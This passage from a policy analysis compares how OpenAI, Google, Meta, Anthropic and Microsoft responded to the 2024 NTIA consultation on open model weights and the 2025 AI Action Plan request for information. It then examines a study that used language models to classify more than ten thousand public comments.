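OpenAI and Meta disagreed about how much safer it is to keep weights private. OpenAI argued from its own history. It released GPT-2, a 2019 text generator, in stages and published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. In 2020 it offered the more capable GPT-3 only through an API, partly to earn money and partly so it could respond to misuse.

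OpenAI's best evidence was a recent case in which it and Microsoft detected and disrupted several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI argued that this would have been impossible with public weights, because the hackers could have run the models on their own machines. The case shows a real advantage of closed models, but it does not show how much harm the disruption prevented, since the groups may have moved to another model.

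Meta replied, in effect, that closed models offer an "illusion of security". It argued that their weights can leak or be stolen, and that people who find a way around an API's safeguards are unlikely to report it. After a leak, Meta said, only the developer knows enough about the model to limit the damage, whereas outside researchers can look for flaws in an open model from the start. Meta reported that developers had sent in dozens of bug reports, feature requests and improvements for Llama 2, which led to changes in its next models. It also admitted that a developer cannot patch an open model the way it patches ordinary software.

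Some of Meta's evidence is too weak to support its conclusions. To show that open and closed models were converging, Meta pointed out that Llama 2 beat GPT-3 on many benchmarks. But GPT-3 was almost four years old by then, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 a year earlier, so the comparison shows only that open models were catching up with old closed ones. Meta then wrote that open models would match and exceed closed ones and that there was "no empirical evidence or reason to believe otherwise", which is far too strong.

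Meta's main example of low marginal risk was phishing. Criminals have long been able to write phishing emails, which cause harm only when someone acts on them. Defences such as multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, work whether a person or a model wrote the email. The argument is convincing for phishing because good defences exist, but it would be harder to make for biological weapons, where OpenAI thought that screening of synthetic DNA orders and detection of new outbreaks still needed improvement.

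### Models that did not exist yet

None of the developers claimed that the open models of March 2024 were too dangerous to publish. Where they differed was over later models.

OpenAI cited its own study of whether GPT-4 helps people create biological threats, which it summarised as finding "no significant marginal risk". The study compared people who had GPT-4 and the internet with a baseline group that had only the internet, so it did not measure whether open weights are riskier than an API.

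OpenAI believed that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more to build, whether open or closed, should assess the potential for catastrophic harm and reduce any high risk before release. It thought developers of cheaper models should not be expected to do the same, because those models seemed much less dangerous and the assessments could take up a large part of a small budget.

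Equal treatment would still restrict open models more. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy for catastrophic risks, OpenAI would not deploy a model rated "High" or "Critical" unless safeguards brought the risk down to "Medium". Many safeguards, such as user monitoring, run on the developer's servers, and people who have the weights can avoid or remove them. OpenAI acknowledged this and suggested that the way to make such an open release safer might be to strengthen society's defences first, for example by giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to the model.

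Google was the most cautious of the companies. It believed that the benefits of many open models still outweighed the risks, but that some future models should face a "strong presumption" against open release. It gave six reasons why open weights raise a model's risk:

- Nobody can recall weights once others have copied them.
- Bad actors can retrain a model for harmful purposes, even if its licence forbids this.
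- An attacker can hide malicious code in a download, and flaws can spread to the models that others build from it.
- Developers cannot easily apply central safeguards, such as output filters, across many platforms and devices.
- A model may turn out to have abilities that nobody understood at release.
- Several open models used together may create a danger that no single developer assessed.

The fifth reason limits how far anyone can rely on estimates of marginal risk. Google warned that a developer could publish a model under a "false premise of limited marginal risk", citing research on improvements made after training, such as better tools or prompts. Most of the improvements surveyed raised benchmark performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A risk estimate made on release day may therefore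 be too low a year later, when the weights can no longer be withdrawn.

Google wrote that guidelines could ask developers to offer their most capable models through an API "for an extended period of time without major safety incidents" before publishing the weights. But in a footnote it urged the Commerce Department to be cautious about restrictions until definitions were more precise, and criticised rules that rely on computing power alone. A coder might label Google a supporter of restrictions after reading only the executive summary, or an opponent after reading only the footnote. "Conditional" is the best code for the two passages together, although Google never specified whether the presumption of releasing through an API first should be a law, a technical standard or a company practice.

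Meta also accepted that some models should stay closed, at least at first. It had shared its Audiobox speech model only with selected researchers because people could use it to imitate voices, and it had not released a model that decodes images from brain activity. It wanted NIST to develop tests and thresholds to guide companies on "how and whether" to release a model, though they would still make the decision themselves.

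### Responsibility for misuse

Google asked NTIA to recognise that developers, deployers (the businesses that build models into products) and users share responsibility for safety. But it wanted policies to hold the party closest to the end user legally responsible, because that party knows how people are using the product, which a developer of open weights cannot check. Developers would still have to follow good safety practices, but most of the legal risk would pass to the businesses using their models.

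"Shared responsibility" alone is a misleading summary of Google's position, because two companies could both support it and still disagree about who should pay for harm. Communications Daily led its report with the call for new liability frameworks, a subject OpenAI did not mention.

Meta focused more on where the rules would come from. It asked for a bipartisan federal law, built on the government's work on standards, to avoid "a fragmented regulatory environment across the U.S." Meta did not describe the duties such a law would impose or explicitly ask Congress to override state laws, though its wording sounds like a request for preemption. A careful coder would record only support for a federal law. Requests for preemption became much more prominent in the 2025 filings.

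According to Communications Daily, Microsoft wanted consistent definitions so that policymakers could target the features that create risk, such as how widely a model is deployed or whether others can modify it. It favoured voluntary frameworks while international standards were still being written. The Open Source Initiative reports that Microsoft also wanted officials to consult open-source communities about the effects of any policy and adjust it to limit harm to innovation.

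### Hugging Face and the other open-model companies

Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models, but according to the Open Source Initiative, it recommended standards for best practice and asked the government to prioritise safety by design during development and deployment. It defended open weights because they help competition, innovation and public understanding of AI.

Other companies with a stake in open models defended them more strongly. Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses, wanted the government to allow open weights "even at the frontier level" and to place obligations on deployers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned NTIA about claims from AI companies "seeking to insulate themselves from market competition".

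Hugging Face also influenced how its larger rivals described openness. Meta quoted an earlier Hugging Face comment to NIST about a "gradient of openness", the idea that openness comes in degrees, from a wholly private model through API access to public weights, code and data. Google cited a paper on the same idea by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which NTIA's notice had also cited. The idea suited Google, which could call Gemma open while its licence banned harmful uses, and Meta, which could publish weights without publishing training data.

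### Do the positions follow business interest?

Meta's position closely fits its interests. It opposed limits on open weights, but it also opposed any requirement to give outsiders unrestricted access to training data, arguing that this would greatly increase privacy risks. That concern may be sincere, but such access would also have increased Meta's legal risk, and Aaronson attributes AI companies' secrecy about data partly to the copyright lawsuits they face.

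Google's position also fits its commercial interests. Its caution about publishing the most capable models would have restricted it little, since it already kept its strongest models closed, but would have seriously constrained Meta. Placing liability near the end user would protect Google as the publisher of Gemma but expose it where it sells AI products directly to consumers.

OpenAI is the clearest exception. It sells access to closed models and would benefit if rivals could not give away similar ones, yet it asked for no restrictions on open weights. It also opposed expecting risk assessments from developers of cheaper models, including many of its open competitors. The assessments it did support would have applied to its own models first. They would not have cost it much, however, because it was already doing them and put their cost at "a small fraction" of development. Andreessen Horowitz's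 warning about self-interested AI companies doesn't describe this filing well.

Microsoft's position is not useful for testing the theory, because its cloud offered both closed and open models, and voluntary frameworks threatened neither business. GitHub described the consultation as a way to find out "whether policy measures may be needed". That view suits a hosting site that might have had to police uploads, but a neutral observer might also hold it.

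The test is seriously limited because none of these companies is known to have asked for an immediate legal duty that would have burdened it much. Statements against a company's interest are more informative. Meta admitted that open models are harder to fix, OpenAI listed the benefits of open weights for researchers, and Google noted that bad actors can also break the safeguards on closed models.

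### Aaronson's study of the inquiry

Aaronson used a landscape analysis, which maps the participants in a debate and their stakes in it. Her team listed all the respondents and grouped them by how they described themselves in their comments or on their websites. She then compared NTIA's conduct with the International Association for Public Participation's scale, which runs from informing the public to giving it the final decision. Her paper is mainly about the process and does not classify each company's position.

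After removing duplicates, Aaronson counted 326 comments:

| Type of respondent | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 74% |
| Firms | 30 | 9% |
| Think tanks and university research groups | 25 | 8% |
| Non-profits and charities | 17 | 5% |
| Business or trade associations | 9 | 3% |
| Other | 4 | 1% |

Most respondents concentrated on one or two of the 52 questions, but Databricks was one of the few to answer them all. Of the individuals who commented, 81 (34%) were anonymous, and they account for about a quarter of all comments. Their anonymity makes it hard to judge what stake they had, but it hardly affects a comparison of companies, which file under their own names.

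Aaronson concluded that NTIA had informed and consulted the public but done little to involve it, and that its final report barely referred to the comments. She found no evidence of round tables, although she accepted that NTIA might have held some. The final report, NTIA (2024), mentions two public events. NTIA agreed to discuss the consultation with her and then cancelled, so her paper does not include the agency's side.

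The companies differed in how fully they answered NTIA's questions, which makes their filings harder to compare. Google replied to all nine numbered questions, combining the second and third, but did not answer most sub-questions separately. Meta worked through many of the sub-questions one by one. OpenAI wrote a short essay without question numbers, although NTIA had asked respondents to include them. Google wrote pages on liability and OpenAI wrote nothing on it, but this does not prove that Google cared more about the subject, since OpenAI may have chosen not to answer that question.

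Meta's filing is many times longer than OpenAI's, so it is fairer to compare the companies on questions they all addressed than to count their requests. OpenAI, Google and Meta all discussed how open weights compare with the alternatives, what developers should test before release, and what the government should do. All three wanted the government to help develop better ways to test models, and none asked it to restrict current open models. They disagreed mainly about future models, where Google was the most willing to keep weights private.

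Studies and articles give different totals for the number of comments the inquiry received. NTIA announced 332 in April 2024. Aaronson counted 326, possibly because she removed duplicates. The Open Source Initiative gives 362 without explanation. It may have used the count of comments received on Regulations.gov, which can be higher than the number an agency publishes. The difference does not matter for comparing frontier developers, but it would change any percentage of all comments, so a study should state which total it uses.

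### What NTIA concluded

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks, evaluate it regularly and be ready to act if the risks grew.

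## The 2025 AI Action Plan filings, compared by company

President Trump took office six months after NTIA advised the government to keep collecting evidence on open weights. He rescinded the Biden order that had led to NTIA's inquiry, and on 23 January 2025 he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order required officials to write an AI Action Plan, and they asked the public what it should contain, so this consultation covered AI policy as a whole.

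### What the request asked

The plan was meant to sustain American dominance in AI and to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hamper private companies, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025). Lynne Parker, a senior OSTP official, called the request the "first step in securing and advancing American AI dominance", as quoted in Lima-Strong's *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (2025).

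On 11 February, five days after the request opened, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". *America crafts an AI action plan*, in the newsletter Platformer, set this remark beside the companies' filings. The United States also declined to sign the summit's pledge on safe and secure AI, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Every company therefore had at least three weeks to take the administration's attitude into account before filing.

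The companies wrote their filings soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable open-weight model, in January 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all used R1 as evidence, but for different policies.

The request only suggested topics, so each company decided what to discuss and what to put first. The order of topics is therefore better evidence of a company's priorities than in NTIA's inquiry, which had set questions.

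### What each company asked for

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published their filings in full. The descriptions of Meta's and Microsoft's filings below come from press accounts, so they may omit requests that no journalist mentioned.

OpenAI (2025) filed on 13 March and used all 15 pages. Chris Lehane, its vice president of global affairs, signed a five-page introduction about competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The requests cover five areas: state laws, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and government use of AI. OpenAI presented nearly all of them in terms of competition with China, arguing that Chinese developers would gain from American state regulation, strict copyright rules and slow construction of data centres. Most of the requests were for public money, faster approvals or freedom from rules. One request would instead bind companies like OpenAI, by "requiring AI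 companies to provide meaningful amounts of compute to public universities".

Anthropic had filed a week earlier. It put national security first, with sections on testing models, export controls and the security of AI laboratories, and then turned to energy, government procurement and the economic effects of AI. Anthropic proposed a conditional rule on testing, and most of its other requests were for work by the government itself. For example, it wanted the Census Bureau to ask Americans how they use AI, and the White House and Congress to examine how AI might change the tax base. It also proposed voluntary disclosure, urging the administration to "encourage" companies to reveal more about how they develop, test and protect their models. Anthropic made no request about state AI laws or copyright, although its filing was five pages under the limit.

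Google filed on the same day as OpenAI. Its filing began with energy, export controls and research funding, then asked for a federal framework covering state laws, training data and workforce skills, and then turned to government use of AI and, last, international policy. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025) covers severe risks mostly on page 10 of 12, in the international section. There Google asked the Commerce Department and NIST to create voluntary evaluations, guidelines for scaling up models responsibly, and safety benchmarks. Google framed the filing mainly around innovation and economic competition, and complained that policymakers had "paid disproportionate attention to the risks".

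Google also repeated its 2024 argument that developers should not be held responsible for misuse by customers or end users. Its blog summary of the filing does not include this request.

Most of Meta's filing was about open weights, according to Platformer, which received a copy from the company. Meta called open models "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China" and opposed export controls on them. It also wanted President Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, written after the government released the comments, reports that Meta also urged federal agencies to use open models wherever possible and warned that differing state rules would raise costs.

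Microsoft concentrated on infrastructure, skills and data. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* relied on a summary of the filing, in which Microsoft asked for faster permits for data centres and energy projects, a stronger electricity grid, and support for NIST. PYMNTS reported that the company also supported laws against deepfake fraud, which would be binding but apparently aimed at fraudsters rather than the companies that build models.

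No filing from xAI is known. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, noted in its comparison of the filings that xAI's founder, Elon Musk, was then reported to be leading the Department of Government Efficiency. He had more direct ways to make his views known, but this does not show whether xAI filed or why it might not have.

The table compares the five companies' filings. "Not reported" means that the press accounts do not mention the topic, and "no request" means that the full text of the company's filing contains no request on it.

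| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main frame | Competition with China | National security, then prosperity | Innovation and economic competition | Competition with China | US leadership in AI |
| Preemption | Exempt companies in a voluntary scheme from state rules on frontier model security | No request | Override state laws that affect frontier models | Objects to fragmented state rules; explicit request not reported | Not reported |
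| Export controls | Put more countries in the least restricted group; tighten controls on China | Tighten controls on chips and on certain model weights | Reduce the burden on cloud providers; fund enforcement | Oppose controls on open models | Not reported in the filing |
| Open weights | Keep both open and closed models; balance any controls | Not addressed directly | No request | Oppose restrictions | Not reported |
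| Government testing of models | Voluntary | Required if evidence shows critical risks | Voluntary | Not reported | Supports NIST |
| Energy and infrastructure | Public finance, new transmission lines, special economic zones | 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027, faster permits | Transmission and permitting reform | Not reported | Stronger grid, faster permits |
| Government use of AI | Faster security approval, custom models for national security | Add AI wherever staff process text, images, audio or video | Simpler procurement, compatible cloud systems | Use open models where possible | AI in defence and cybersecurity |
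| Copyright | Defend fair use at home and abroad | No request | Keep fair use and text-mining exceptions | Executive order on fair use | Not reported; wants access to government data |

The companies agreed most readily on energy. Anthropic expected that training a single frontier model would need about five gigawatts by 2027 and proposed a national target of 50 gigawatts. Google cited a projection that demand from AI data centres would grow by almost 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic was asking the United States to build more in about two years than the growth Google cited for the whole world over a similar period.

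### Two versions of preemption

OpenAI and Google both wanted federal law to override state AI laws, but they wanted different things in return for it or in place of it.

Under OpenAI's proposal, companies could choose to work with the federal government, let it test their models and keep it informed about risks. In return, they would receive protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on frontier model security, and the government would make it easier for them to win contracts.

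*American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) described OpenAI as not wanting federal legislation. OpenAI did not want binding federal rules for developers, but it did want a federal law that would preempt state rules, and it acknowledged in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress".

Google asked for federal preemption of "state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". This wording covers more than OpenAI's. A state law about chatbots for children, for example, could affect a frontier model without concerning its security. Google wanted a "unified national framework" in place of state laws but did not describe the duties it would contain. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* pointed out that much depends on what that framework would be.

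The codebook records two requests each from OpenAI and Google, one on state laws and one on the federal scheme to replace them. Both companies opposed state laws. The codebook lists the strength of the federal scheme as "voluntary" for OpenAI and unspecified for Google. According to Axios, the technology lobbying group TechNet wanted a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards were in place.

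OpenAI's evidence for the burden of state law was weak. It cited 781 AI-related bills introduced that year, but most bills never become law, and IAPP noted that some of them would not place requirements on private companies. The only example OpenAI named was SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor had vetoed in September 2024. Colorado's AI law, which was due to take effect the following year, would have been a better example.

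### Chips and model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups for exports of advanced American chips. Fewer than 20 close partners could buy without a cap. Most other countries faced limits, and China and countries under a US arms embargo faced the strictest controls.

Anthropic wanted the rule tightened. Buyers in the middle group could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review, and Anthropic thought smugglers might take advantage of this. It wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the United States before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. It also asked the government to control exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sold to China.

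OpenAI proposed keeping the three groups of countries but moving many countries into the first and removing the caps there. On China, it was closer to Anthropic than most comparisons suggest. It proposed extending controls to chips used for large-scale inference (running a trained model) and reinforcement learning. Anthropic objected to the H20 chip for the same reason, arguing that it was good at generating text, which reinforcement learning depends on. OpenAI never named the H20, so a search for the chip's name would miss its request.

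Google criticised the diffusion rule for putting "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", but agreed with Anthropic that the agency enforcing export controls needed more resources. Microsoft also wanted more countries in the top group, though Meyer's source for this was a blog post by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, not the filing.

These positions closely match the companies' business interests. Google and Microsoft rent out computing power abroad, so limits on chips cost them sales. Anthropic has no cloud business, and the strict limits it favors would make it harder for Chinese rivals to catch up. But they would also be costly for some of Anthropic's backers, including Google, which held 14% of the company at the time, according to the same Transformer newsletter.

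Meta and Anthropic appear to contradict each other on model weights, but Anthropic may not have been referring to open models. Platformer quoted Meta's warning that export controls on open models would take the United States "out of that race". Anthropic recommended "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights" without saying which ones, and the four specific proposals that follow cover chips, smuggling agreements and enforcement, not weights. The diffusion rule already controlled the weights of the most capable closed models and exempted published ones, so Anthropic may only have wanted to keep that arrangement. A coder should record that Anthropic supported controls on some weights and leave open whether it wanted them for open models.

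OpenAI took a middle position. It called open versus closed models "a false choice" and wanted any controls on weights to balance protecting American technology against spreading it. Google did not discuss open weights, though a year earlier it had told NTIA that some future models should face a strong presumption against open release.

### Testing, and who may refuse it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all wanted the federal government to be able to test models for national security risks. They disagreed about whether companies could refuse. OpenAI described its scheme as "purely voluntary and optional", and Google asked for "voluntary technical evaluations".

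Anthropic wanted testing to become compulsory if there was evidence of critical risks, but it did not specify how much evidence would be enough or who would decide. It cited evidence from its own tests, which found "concerning improvements" in the ability of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, to help with parts of biological weapons development. It had also tested R1, and said that the model did not have dangerous capabilities itself but answered most questions about biological weapons even when the malicious purpose was obvious. From this Anthropic concluded that the government should be able to test future models quickly, whatever country they came from, but it did not ask for a ban on such models.

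Google supported testing in the United States but asked for limits on testing abroad. Under what it called "home government" testing, a developer would cooperate with its own government on a narrow set of assessments, and other countries would accept the results. Companies would not have to repeat similar tests in every market, and foreign governments could not make their own tests a condition of selling an American model. This position is best coded as two requests, one supporting voluntary tests in the United States and one opposing additional tests elsewhere.

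The companies also differed on the US AI Safety Institute, which was losing staff at the time. Anthropic asked the administration to "preserve" it and build on the testing agreements it had signed with developers. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it as a single point of contact between companies and the government. Google proposed similar tasks for the Commerce Department and NIST without naming the institute. Transformer reported that Michael Kratsios, the nominee to run OSTP, had said only that he would assess the institute, so Anthropic was making a request the administration might well refuse.

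The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made an argument for the institute that suited the administration better. According to Just Security, the think tank warned that states would write their own safety standards if the federal government did not. Anthropic did not make this argument or mention state laws.

### Copyright

OpenAI made the most dramatic argument about copyright. It wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on everything and American companies had no access under fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Its requests were milder, asking the government to resist foreign copyright rules, assess how much data American companies could use, open up government data, and watch the lawsuits and intervene where necessary. Platformer described this as a push for a "firm declaration" that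 training is fair use, but only Meta is reported to have asked for one. An executive order would not have settled the question, because courts decide what counts as fair use.

Google also defended fair use and exceptions for text and data mining, but it did not claim that America would otherwise lose to China. *More on Various AI Action Plans*, a critical commentary on the filings, noted this difference and that Google's wording left room for paying rights holders. More than 400 people in the film industry signed a submission opposing the companies' position, arguing that AI companies could negotiate licences, as other industries do.

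### What members left to the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, the trade body to which all five companies in the table belong, mainly asked for research into measuring AI risks and for continued government testing. It also wanted new facilities for testing models at places such as Sandia National Laboratories, and wanted national security agencies to share more information with each other.

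Two of the Frontier Model Forum's requests have no close match in the OpenAI, Anthropic or Google filings. The first is support for voluntary programmes in which government experts test models before and after release. Anthropic and OpenAI asked for testing but did not specify that any of it should happen before release, and Google mentioned pre-release testing only to object to foreign governments duplicating it. The second is closer work with foreign testing bodies to find gaps in the evidence and develop better safeguards. Google also wanted international cooperation, but mainly so that one set of tests would be enough.

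The Forum also gave public safety as a reason for testing, alongside national security. Its members' own testing requests relied on national security alone.

Meta gained the most from being represented by the Forum. Press accounts of Meta's own filing mention no request about testing or severe risk, so it may have supported such requests only through the Forum's filing. This could be a sensible division of labour, since the Forum employs specialists in these subjects and Meta had other points to make. But the Forum's requests were also easy to support, because they would have created no duties for members and asked for public money to develop tests that the companies themselves need. It is also harder to tell how much a member cares about a request when it is made through a trade body.

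The Forum's joint text omitted Anthropic's most demanding safety requests. The Forum did not ask for compulsory testing under any conditions. It asked the government to work with foreign safety institutes but did not mention the American one, which was the institute under threat. Any member could have blocked either request, so their absence does not show which member objected, or whether anyone proposed them.

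### Tactics or real priorities

There is good evidence that the companies tailored their filings to the White House. OpenAI's filing opens with a quotation from Trump's executive order, and both OpenAI and Google quote Vance's Paris speech on their first page. Anthropic begins by supporting American "dominance and leadership". When critics objected to OpenAI's filing, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon openly defended it as tactical. As quoted by Transformer, Roon thought OpenAI was "crafting their communication to the audience" and had to work out what the White House would accept.

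Platformer observed that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek to justify policies they had been lobbying for since before most people had heard of DeepSeek. It also compared Anthropic's use of national security language to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter. If that comparison is right, Anthropic may have been worried about more AI risks than its filing mentions.

Google's silence on open weights is harder to explain unless it was tactical. Google had warned NTIA about their risks a year earlier, but now it could choose its own topics and was addressing an administration that disliked talk of risk. The silence may instead reflect the fact that NTIA had asked specifically about open weights and OSTP had not. However, Google did discuss patent reviews and watermarks, which OSTP had not asked about specifically either.

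Several of the requests would have annoyed the people reading them, which is the best evidence that they were sincere. Google asked the Trump administration to use its immigration powers to help companies recruit foreign experts. For AI in national security, it recommended "preserving existing risk-management guidelines," which dated from the Biden administration. Anthropic defended an institute that the administration was shrinking and cited Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI as a framework worth using.

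Several requests also predate the filings. In November 2024, before R1 appeared and before Trump took office, Meta's *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) had already framed open models as a competition with China, arguing that American ones should prevail. OpenAI wrote that its proposals came from its Economic Blueprint, a policy paper first published in January 2025, except for those on copyright, which it had updated. This is weaker evidence that the requests were sincere, because OpenAI published the Blueprint after Trump had won the election. OpenAI (2025) was still pressing for more electricity when it wrote to OSTP again in October.

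Meta's policy requests stayed much steadier than its release decisions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta planned to keep some of its largest new models proprietary, only a year after it had called open models essential to winning the race. By August 2026 it was promoting open models again, and Mark Zuckerberg was arguing in an essay that policy should reduce the disadvantages American developers face against Chinese rivals, including in training data (Fortune, *Meta brandishes open source AI models again*, 2026). The contrast suggests that Meta valued the freedom to publish weights when that suited its business.

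The companies probably wanted most of what they requested, but tailored their reasons to the new administration. The requests match the companies' businesses, and several appear both before and after the consultation, while the reasons use the administration's vocabulary. OpenAI's copyright requests are therefore good evidence of what it wanted from the government, but its plea about losing the race is weak evidence of how it judges China's progress.

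In March 2025 Anthropic asked the government to "encourage" companies to disclose more about their models. After the White House published the plan that July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the many recommendations that reflected its filing, but called "AI development transparency standards" a crucial next step. Standards are firmer than encouragement, so Anthropic may have asked for less in March than it wanted, as a tactic. Or it may have changed its mind by July.

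Google's position also changed. In 2025 it complained that policymakers paid too much attention to risk. Its later policy paper, *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America*, cited advances in cybersecurity and biology as evidence that the most advanced models need "appropriate safeguards and protocols". Either Google had played down its concerns for the new administration, or more capable models had given it new ones. The two documents don't show which.

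## Thousands of comments classified by language models

One person can read the frontier developers' Action Plan filings in a day or two, but reading all 10,068 responses to that request would take about 840 hours at five minutes each. Several research teams have therefore used language models to classify the responses. Their results show where the companies stand among thousands of other respondents, but they are much less reliable as descriptions of any one company, because an error that has a negligible effect on the totals can completely change how a single filing looks.

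### How a language model codes a comment

Researchers first convert each comment, often a PDF, into plain text. They then write a prompt that serves as a codebook, listing the labels, defining each one and specifying the answer format. A script sends the model the prompt with one comment at a time and stores the resulting labels in a table. Researchers don't have to train the model for the task, and they can change the codebook by editing the prompt and running the script again.

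Researchers can also require the model to justify each label with a short reason or a quotation, so that a person can check the label faster, without reading the whole comment. However, the model can give a plausible reason for a wrong label, and a quotation shows only that the words appear in the comment.

Only a comparison with human coders can show whether a model labels comments correctly. Two people label a random sample, and researchers calculate their agreement (kappa) with each other and then with the model. If the people can't agree on a label, there is no standard for judging the model. As with human coders, the test has to use comments that weren't used to improve the codebook, which here is the prompt.

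Some projects, such as *DOCKET* (2026), a collection of American rulemaking comments labelled by a language model, include a human check of the labels. The best-known study of the Action Plan responses has no such check for its main result.

### Six worldviews for 10,068 responses

Carvão and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an inexpensive Google model, to label every Action Plan response, and closely read 45 of the filings themselves. Those 45 came from 16 "Big Tech" companies, 5 smaller technology companies, 4 venture capital organisations, 6 industry associations, 3 companies outside technology, and 11 universities, advocacy groups and think tanks.

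For each response, Gemini had to identify the submitter, assign it to one of three groups (Big Tech, Small Tech or Civil Society), pick a main and a secondary worldview, and mark the response "keep" or "discard". It also had to justify the group in one sentence and the worldviews in another. The prompt defined Big Tech as a list of 16 names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Uber, Verizon and Lockheed Martin. The six worldviews came from an earlier paper by Carvão and other co-authors.

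| Worldview | Main concern in the prompt's definition | Some of the cue phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Speed, innovation, less regulation | "cut red tape", "compete with China" |
| Responsible AI Advocate | Fairness, accountability, transparency | "bias mitigation", "human oversight" |
| Open AI Innovator | Open-source AI and open data | "open weights", "democratize" |
| Safety Advocate | Long-term and catastrophic risks | "AI alignment", "containment" |
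| Public Interest AI | Public welfare and individual rights | "consent", "opt-out" |
| National Security Hawk | AI as a strategic asset | "export controls", "containment" |

Gemini discarded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague. One of them was "Please bring some data centers to Utah!", a policy request similar to those several companies made. After the researchers corrected a few errors by hand, the final data contained 16 responses from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from Civil Society. Each response received one or two worldview labels, for a total of 18,703. The 463 responses with only one label all came from Civil Society, and most of them attacked generative AI, especially its use of copyrighted work.

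Civil Society is a misleading name for the largest group. IAPP's *AI in every home* counted about 755 responses from organisations of all kinds and found that the vast majority of the rest came from individuals. If about 265 of those organisations were technology companies or their investors, roughly 95% of the Civil Society responses came from individuals. Carvão and colleagues' charts for the group therefore mostly describe individuals, but their written account relies on about 20 organisations, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, JP Morgan Chase and several trade associations.

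Carvão and colleagues also call the responses a "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI". People chose whether to respond, and some did so as part of campaigns, so the responses cannot represent the public as a survey does. Tran and colleagues reproduce two nearly identical letters objecting to the copyright requests of OpenAI and Google, one from an artist in the animation industry and one from the owner of a small business with clients in entertainment. Carvão and colleagues do not describe removing near-copies like these.

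### What the study found about the companies

The findings on individual companies come mostly from the close reading. The table shows the worldviews under which Carvão and colleagues discuss each company.

| Company | Worldviews | Positions they cite |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accelerationist | Laws and bureaucracy slow innovation |
| Meta | Accelerationist, Open AI Innovator, National Security Hawk | Open models support US leadership; no export controls on them |
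| Amazon | Accelerationist, National Security Hawk | More power lines and generation; classified cloud systems for government |
| Microsoft | Responsible AI Advocate, National Security Hawk | Public trust, money for NIST; AI for defence and intelligence agencies |
| IBM | Responsible AI Advocate, Open AI Innovator | Voluntary impact assessments; open weights improve safety |
| Google | Responsible AI Advocate, Accelerationist | Rules in proportion to risk; federal override of state laws |
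| Anthropic | Safety Advocate, National Security Hawk | Testing for national security risks; export controls |

They found two camps among the large companies. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon mainly wanted speed and less regulation. Microsoft and IBM, which have long sold technology to other businesses, also wanted rapid investment but argued that customers would adopt AI only if they trusted it. IBM, for instance, preferred voluntary assessments of high-risk systems to mandatory outside audits, and wanted separate obligations for developers and deployers of AI. Advocacy for safety was "largely absent", with Anthropic the notable exception.

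Carvão and colleagues' close reading adds detail that press accounts lacked. Microsoft wanted American defence and intelligence agencies to make full use of domestic models, and named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as adversaries. Carvão and colleagues also report that Meta called for federal preemption, although they quote only a complaint about differing state laws ("unworkable regulatory environment"). Because they also described Anthropic's conditional request for testing as a call for mandatory testing, it would be sensible to check Meta's filing before recording a request for preemption.

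The paper's account of Amazon is weaker. It groups Amazon with Anthropic as seeing open models as a security risk, but the passage it quotes asks the government to consider "how AI can support efforts to enhance cyber defense", which is unrelated to whether model weights are public. This mistake seems to come from the human reading, so close readings need checking as well as the models' classifications.

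### What the 85% agreement measures

Before labelling the full set, Carvão and colleagues compared labels from two models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The labels for institution type matched in about 99% of cases, and those for worldview in about 85%. The researchers chose Gemini because it cost much less.

The 85% is how often two models gave the same answer, not how often the labels were correct. Both models worked from the same definitions, so a badly written definition could lead both to the same mistake. The researchers also read 45 filings themselves, which would have made a good test of accuracy, but they don't report how often their reading matched Gemini's labels.

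The agreement figure also applies to an earlier version of the prompt. After the comparison, Carvão and colleagues added counterexamples and rules for ambiguous cases, mainly to separate Responsible AI Advocates, Public Interest AI and National Security Hawks. These changes may well have improved the labels, but there is no agreement figure for the final prompt.

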